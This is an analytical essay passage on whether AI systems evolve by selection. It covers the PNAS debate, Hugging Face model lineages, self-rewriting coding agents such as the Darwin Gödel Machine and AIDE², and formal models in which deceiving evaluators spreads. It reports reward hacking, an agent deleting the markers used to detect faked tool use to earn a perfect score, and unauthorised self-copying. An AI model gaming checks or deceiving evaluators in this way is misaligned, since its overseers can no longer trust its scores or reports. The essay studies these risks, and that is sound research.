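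An AI system that understood what its developers were selecting for might pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich object that a system would already have to be selfish to do this, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. Selection could explain it only if deceptive systems became gradually more selfish over many generations without their developers noticing and selecting against it. This objection doesn't rule out deception that arises in other ways, and their paper sets aside the argument that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to preserve itself.

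Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI could be dangerous, since an army could breed AI systems to be lethal. They also agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems reproduced without supervision and competed for computing time and money, selfish and dominant ones could evolve and gravely endanger people. Even then, they think advanced systems might plan their own evolution, in which case it would not be blind.

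### Family resemblance among AI models

Hendrycks defended the heredity condition mostly with general reasoning and examples. The condition can be tested with data from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, because many models there are modified versions of others and are labeled with the model they came from. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg collected records of 1.86 million models and reconstructed their family trees. One model from IBM had 18 direct descendants, only two of which had descendants of their own.

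To measure resemblance, the researchers treated each model's metadata as its DNA. This short record lists details such as the model's task, languages and licence. They counted the terms in each record, gave more weight to rare terms, and scored how closely two records matched. They also compared model cards, the longer documents in which developers describe their models. The main analysis included only fine-tuned models, which developers make by training an existing model further, and left out merges, which combine two or more parent models.

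Models from the same family resembled each other much more than randomly chosen pairs did, as expected if traits are inherited. But siblings, meaning models fine-tuned from the same parent, were on average more alike than parent and child. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern. If each child inherits a long list of traits and changes a random 10% of them to something new, it still shares 90% with its parent, but two siblings share only about $0.9^2$, or 81%, because each has made its own changes. If all the children make the same changes, they still share 90% with their parent but 100% with one another. Laufer and colleagues concluded that changes on Hugging Face are frequent and tend to go in the same direction.

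About 15% of some 320,000 parent-child pairs of models had different licences. The 20 most common licences can be ranked so that 84% of the changes went in the same direction. Licences tended to change from restrictive commercial ones to permissive ones, sometimes apparently in breach of the parent's terms. Fine-tuned models also listed fewer languages than their parents and drifted towards English. Their model cards were about half as long, and some 30% of derived models had cards labelled as automatically generated.

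The study is evidence of heredity in what developers write about their models. It is much weaker evidence of heredity in how the models behave, because the researchers did not compare the models' behaviour or their weights, the learned numbers that determine that behaviour. Some of the resemblance may come from the website's forms and the software that fills in the cards.

Laufer and colleagues interpret the trends as responses to environmental pressures, such as demand for English-language products. But a change of licence between a parent model and its offspring belongs to the part of Price's equation that measures how offspring differ from their parents, so these trends are not yet evidence of selection. To show selection, the researchers would have to find, for example, that models with permissive licences have more descendants *because* of their licences. The trends they found are directed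 variation, which Boudry and Friederich would expect when developers make the changes.

### The exchange in *PNAS*

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*). The abstract distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments. They cite Tierra as an example of an ecosystem. The distinction is close to Boudry and Friederich's between domestication and going feral, but Müller, Szathmáry and Steels think that AI development is moving towards uncontrolled selection and that breeding AI is itself risky.

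In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes their objections to his work with Friederich and answers each one. He published a shorter version as a letter in *PNAS* in July, alongside a reply from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry.

One objection is that AI has no single breeder. Anyone can copy and modify an openly published model, so users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread, which looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding, as when thousands of farmers produced medieval crop varieties without a central plan. He adds that people with different tastes should pull AI in different directions, as they did with dogs, making it less likely that one selfish type will take over everywhere. The Hugging Face data give some reason to doubt this, because thousands of developers independently changed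 licences in much the same direction. Licences are not personality traits, but the example shows that independent choices can converge when people face similar incentives.

The objection about later selection is that a company may select for docility, but after release social media platforms may favour whatever holds people's attention, and criminals may favour whatever gets past a filter. Boudry agrees that this could do harm. He compares it to tobacco companies designing addictive cigarettes, where the harm comes from the pursuit of profit and not from blind evolution. That comparison is a reasonable account of who is to blame, but it doesn't help much to predict which traits will spread. If only messages that evade a filter are copied, evasive systems will spread whether or not anyone wanted evasiveness for its own sake.

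Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also argue that AI breeders are selecting for abilities that make control harder. Farmers could breed cows for better milk without making them better at escaping, whereas AI developers want greater cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive them. Boudry replies that ability does not bring a desire to dominate, since chess programs have improved for decades and now far outplay any human, yet are no harder to control. But chess programs are a weak test. Boudry's earlier paper with Friederich described such a program as having a narrow goal and no conception of itself or its place in the world, and said that developers would have strong incentives to build systems that have such a conception.

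The comparison with farm animals also has a weakness, because dog breeders did select for a trait that affects control, namely obedience. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, acknowledges in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that thousands of years of breeding made domesticated species more controllable. Developers can likewise select for obedience and ability together. This becomes difficult if the two conflict, or if developers cannot tell whether a system is really obedient.

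Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that breeders of complex AI will have to judge it by its behaviour, and that their tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 10,000 tests. This explains how a dangerous trait could survive breeding, but not why it would become more common. Müller and colleagues attribute its spread to a trade-off between usefulness and controllability. If less controllable systems are also more useful, developers who select for usefulness will end up with systems that are harder to control.

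The two sides also disagree about deception. The April paper said that AI systems already show deceptive abilities. Boudry attributes most apparent deception to training on human writing, which leads a model to continue a story about a rogue AI in the expected way, and he notes that AI companies retrain models that misbehave. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives a system leverage over people whether it came from evolution or from training. Their reply makes the origin of deception less important to their warning, but it also means that deceptive behaviour alone is not evidence of natural selection.

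The two sides disagree less about what would happen after an escape. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare imperfect control to antibiotics, which kill most bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Boudry accepts the comparison and thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral. He expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI systems helping the defenders. Müller and colleagues want to prevent the race from starting by keeping the reproduction of AI systems under complete and centralised human control.

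Much of the remaining dispute is about the burden of proof. Boudry's letter calls Müller and colleagues' assessment of how close the danger is "overstated". They invoke the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They go further than the declaration, arguing that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. The Rio principle still requires some judgement of whether a measure is worth its cost, and it is not evidence that uncontrolled selection is likely.

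By December 2026 nobody had publicly documented an AI system that kept copying itself outside human control. Müller and colleagues cite research in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and in some cases without authorisation. They say this copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution" but makes a move to uncontrolled selection possible. For that to happen, the copies would have to keep copying themselves and pass on differences that affected how well they spread.

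In another letter to *PNAS*, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) complain that regulators have no way to tell when a system has crossed from one scenario to the other. They propose checking five things: whether a system can create new copies or instances of itself, whether its memories, code or other features persist in them, how those features can change, what selects among the variants, and what access the system has to the outside world. The first four largely restate Lewontin's conditions, but identifying what selects among the variants would also help an auditor predict which traits will spread. Rana and Singh would forbid AI agents from acquiring cloud computing on their own or deploying themselves without supervision. They would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of each system's ancestry, including changes to its prompts,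 memory and tools. Hugging Face's family trees fall well short of this because they include only the parents that someone has recorded.

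## Agents that design their successors, 2025 to 2026

Human developers decide how most models on Hugging Face will differ from their parents. In 2025 and 2026, researchers built AI agents that rewrite their own code and pass the changes on to their offspring. Such an agent can direct variation by guessing which changes are likely to work. Lewontin's conditions can still hold when variation is directed, but the outcome also depends on what the designer tends to change.

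### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had imagined a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. In practice nobody can prove this for most changes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They started with a single coding agent, which consisted of a language model and a small program that let the model run commands and edit files. The model stayed the same throughout, and only the program around it evolved. Each round had four steps:

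1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high test scores and few offspring, but gives every agent some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes an improvement and writes it into its code, which produces a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts programming tasks from a benchmark.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

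After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the test tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of software bugs to fix, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One improvement was an editing tool that could replace a few lines instead of a whole file. Another was to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The changes also helped when the researchers switched the language model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original.

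Zhang and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. When the original agent did all the rewriting, progress soon tapered off. Without an archive, each agent had to build on the latest version, and one bad rewrite held back all later versions. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored below their parents, which a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system in which one agent proposes rewrites of another, which improves code for AI research tasks on a fixed budget. The second agent sees one set of scores while it works, but the system accepts or rejects each rewrite based on a separate set, from data that the agent never sees. In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent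 that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final evolved agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks that were not used in selection, including one in weather forecasting.

Reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing better at the intended task, became less frequent although nobody had selected for that change. On 38 test cases of a kind absent from the selection tasks, the original agent did it in 21 (55%) and the final agent in 12 (32%). The sample is small, and Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which rewrites were responsible. The final agent also carried a rule for discounting lucky high scores, but the rule never changed its choices on the benchmarks outside selection. A feature can evidently persist in a lineage of agents without doing anything useful, so its presence does not prove that selection favoured it.

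Both systems let agents inherit acquired improvements, as Lamarck thought organisms do. The obstacles Hodgson and Knudsen saw to this in nature are much smaller here, because a coding agent can edit the instructions it passes on, and the human-supplied benchmark helps filter out harmful changes.

### Who selects the agents

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that methods like the Darwin Gödel Machine are "edging closer" to uncontrolled selection. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they stress that the process improves the system's own ability to program as well as its benchmark scores. Boudry answers that people chose the benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot, and that success on them largely determines which agents reproduce.

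The details of the experiments support Boudry. Zhang and colleagues kept the rules for choosing parents outside the code that agents could edit, and they ran the agents in sandboxes, which limited how the agents could affect the computers they ran on. In AIDE², agents repeatedly rewrote how they searched for solutions, but they could not change the rule for accepting a rewrite.

These limits are design choices, and researchers have begun to relax them. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a later system called Hyperagents makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes another system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the test evolves along with the agent. Its developers wanted to prevent agents from ceasing to improve once they have learned everything a fixed test can distinguish. People built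 that system, but they have less direct control over what it copies because they no longer set each test.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that breeder-controlled selection also has risks. If a benchmark leaves out safety, they write, repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment over successive generations.

### When redesign works against selection

The Price equation, which Godfrey-Smith applied to short and tall parents, can separate the effect of selection from the effect of redesign. The selection term is the covariance of trait and fitness. Redesign falls under the transmission term, which covers any differences between parents and offspring.

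Suppose that half the agents in a population have fitness 1 and a deception score of 0, and the other half have fitness 3 and a score of 1. The deceptive half will produce three quarters of the next generation. If offspring resemble their parents exactly, the average score rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Now suppose that developers retrain the deceptive agents' offspring and cut their score to 0.2. The change in the average is then

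$$\Delta \bar{Z} = \underbrace{0.25}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{0.75 \times (0.2 - 1)}_{\text{transmission}} = -0.35$$

and the average falls to 0.15. Selection favours deception equally strongly in both cases. To keep the average from rising at all, retraining has to remove at least a third of the deceptive offspring's score.

The equation covers one generation at a time. If the retrained agents still have fitness 3 and nobody changes them further, their share keeps growing, and the average rises to 0.18 in the next generation and eventually to 0.2. An AI system could also redesign its successors to be more deceptive, which would raise the average even if deceptive agents left fewer offspring.

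This helps clarify part of the *PNAS* exchange. Boudry's argument that companies retrain models that misbehave largely concerns transmission. The trade-off between usefulness and controllability that worries Müller and colleagues belongs to the selection term. Both could be right, and the result would depend on which effect is larger.

### Why fitness need not rise

In April 2023, soon after Hendrycks published his argument, the economist Tyler Cowen asked for a formal model in a Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He complained that Hendrycks had reached extreme conclusions by verbal reasoning, although evolutionary biology and economics are full of models. He wanted a model which assumed that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least early on, and that people can give AIs incentives through something like an employment contract.

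Three years later, the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris built a model that includes a version of the first assumption but not the second. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026), each program designs successors. People can't control what it will suggest, but they control how much computing power its descendants get, and this allocation is the program's fitness. Mutations in DNA are roughly reversible, but Harris assumes that AI design never returns to an earlier program, so the possible programs form an endlessly branching tree.

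The geneticist Ronald Fisher showed that average fitness cannot fall if offspring are identical to their parents. It rises in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average. In the example with the deceptive agents, the variance is 1 and the average is 2, so the average rises to 2.5. Once offspring differ from their parents, average fitness can fall. Harris's simplest counterexample is a tree with no branches, in which every program designs exactly one successor and each successor is less fit than the last. Selection has no effect because there are no competing programs, and fitness can fall towards zero.

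An AI system may need to design worse successors for a time in order to succeed later, as happened among the ancestors of the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent. Harris concedes that this seems odd. To allow for such losses, he measures a program's prospects by its lineage exponent, the long-run average factor by which its descendants multiply in each generation. If one lineage doubles every generation and another stays level for one generation and then triples every time, the first is ahead by 4 to 3 after two generations but behind by 8 to 9 after three. Some engineers already select on a similar basis. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides evolution by the productivity of a whole clade, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants.

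Harris gets a firmer result by adding a condition called η-locking. Every program must have at least a fixed probability η, however small, of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness as the original and only ever copies itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges to the highest level that any line of descent can reach or approach. For example, if a program reaches a fitness of 5, its locked copies multiply fivefold every generation, even if its other offspring are less fit, and any lineage that keeps growing more slowly shrinks to a negligible share of the population. If the condition is only that every program has some chance of producing a child at least as fit as itself, the average can rise and fall forever.

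AIDE² has a rough equivalent of locking, because the best agent so far stays in place until a rewrite beats it. But Srikanth and colleagues warn that their grades are noisy, so a worse agent with a lucky grade could replace a better one.

Harris then supposes that an agent's fitness is the sum of contributions from real capability and from deceiving its evaluators, and that successors inherit the two independently. If capability can contribute at most 10 and deception at most 2, the highest possible fitness is 12, but honest agents can reach only 10. Under locking, the population therefore converges on agents that are as capable and as deceptive as possible.

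Much of this conclusion is already in the premises, since any trait that adds to fitness at no cost will tend to spread. But the calculation also shows that gains in capability won't eliminate deception, and that even a small advantage is enough for deception to spread in the long run. The result may not hold if deceiving evaluators makes an agent less capable, or if developers catch and penalise it. The result also complicates Cowen's first assumption, because an AI system can please people by misleading them.

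Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined task, rather than by human judgement. He expects agents would still game the criteria, but selection would no longer favour deceiving people in particular. The difference may be small in practice, since a gamed score can mislead people even when no human does the judging. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, report that one descendant in the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score by removing the markers that researchers used to detect made-up tool use.

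A population with high average fitness can also include a single program that does enormous damage. Harris shows that when the possible harm has no limit, the expected benefit to people can fall without limit even while fitness converges to its maximum.

He describes the model as extremely simplified. The AIs in it do not communicate, form coalitions or adjust their designs to what people and other AIs do. They cannot combine code from two lineages, although developers on Hugging Face already merge models. People keep control of computing power throughout, so the model doesn't cover AIs that have escaped human control.

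### Faster search towards the wrong target

Harris asks where a population of self-designing programs ends up, and Lo and Zhao how fast it gets there. Lo and Zhao credit a 1991 essay by Farmer and Belin with the idea that artificial organisms might take over their own evolution. Farmer and Belin expected this to be far faster than biological evolution, because design would replace random variation and organisms would pass on acquired traits.

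In Lo and Zhao's model, every individual chooses between two actions in each generation. One action succeeds, and anyone who chose the other leaves no offspring. The successful action is determined by chance and is the same for everyone. If action *a* succeeds 60% of the time, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run is one in which 60% of members choose *a*. A lineage that always chose *a* would do better in most generations but would die out the first time *a* failed.

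The simulations begin just after the success rate of *a* has shifted from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already chooses *a* 60% of the time, and all the others still choose it 40% of the time. Lo and Zhao counted how many generations it took, on average, for the growth lost to outdated behaviour to fall to 1% of its initial level:

| Mechanism | What happens in each generation | Generations |
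|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | The better-adapted lineage grows faster | 145 |
| Lamarckian | The other lineage also learns, closing 10% of its remaining gap, and its offspring inherit the result | 22 |
| Agent-directed | Before learning, that lineage also tries one variant, which closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half | 6.2 |

In the Lamarckian case, the gap shrinks by 10% each generation, so after 22 generations it is about 10% of its original size ($0.9^{22} \approx 0.098$). Lost growth is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so it has then fallen to about 1% of its original value. Darwinian adaptation is slow mainly because the adapted lineage starts out rare. If that lineage were missing, the population would never adapt, because the model has no mutation. Inherited learning is not always faster than Darwinian adaptation. If it closes only 1% of the gap in each generation,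 the Lamarckian population takes 223 generations. In the agent-directed case, trying ten variants instead of one cuts the time from 6.2 generations to 3.9.

The evaluator that picks the best variant may be wrong. Suppose its target is 55% when the correct value is 60%. The agents then approach 55% at the same long-run rate as they would have approached 60%, and trying more variants gets them there sooner. They keep improving by the evaluator's measure, but some of the lost growth is never recovered.

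The population as a whole can still recover, because reproduction depends on which action actually succeeds. The lineage that chooses *a* 60% of the time eventually outgrows the one that settled at 55%. But its advantage over that lineage is only about a sixteenth of its advantage over one at 40%, so a small error in the target can take a long time to correct.

For this recovery to happen, a correct lineage must have survived, and something other than the faulty evaluator must determine which agents reproduce. The Darwin Gödel Machine does not meet the second requirement, because its agents used their benchmark results to plan their rewrites and the same benchmark determined their chances of reproducing. AIDE² withholds the data behind its accept-or-reject decisions, which protects against agents that merely fit the visible scores, but not against a poor choice of tasks.

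Some of the speed of agent-directed adaptation in Lo and Zhao's model comes from its assumptions. Every variant in the model moves towards the target, whereas most of the rewrites in AIDE² failed to beat the existing agent. Lo and Zhao also hold the evaluator, the rate of learning and the reach of each variant constant, so their agents never get better at improving themselves.

Srikanth and colleagues tested whether real agents do. They let an evolved agent propose the rewrites in place of the engineers' agent, and ran each version three times, for 50 steps each time. The final grades averaged 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent, and the researchers called the result inconclusive.

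### How blind is a designed variant?

Campbell held that informed guesses rest on earlier blind search. The agents in these experiments made informed guesses, since random changes to their code would mostly have broken it. But they did not know which of their plausible ideas would be improvements. In the main AIDE² run, 92 of 99 rewrites did not replace the best agent so far.

That proportion is not a direct measure of blindness, because each success raised the standard for the next rewrite. The seven successes are not clear evidence of foresight either. In a series of 100 independent scores from the same distribution, the $k$-th score has a $1/k$ chance of being the highest yet. The expected number of new records after the first score is therefore

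$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{100}\approx 4.2$$

The three complete runs of AIDE² accepted seven, two and four rewrites. The results on benchmarks not used for selection are much better evidence of real improvement than these counts.

Campbell's claim can be stretched to cover the agents' guesses, because their language models learned to program largely from code that people had written, much of it by trial and error. Training fits the claim less well. The usual training algorithm calculates from a model's errors which way to adjust its weights, rather than trying changes blindly. A follower of Campbell could still reply that mathematicians found this method through blind search. Even if they did, that wouldn't help predict what the next version of an agent will be like. That requires knowing which changes the current version tends to propose and which of them will score well on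 the test.
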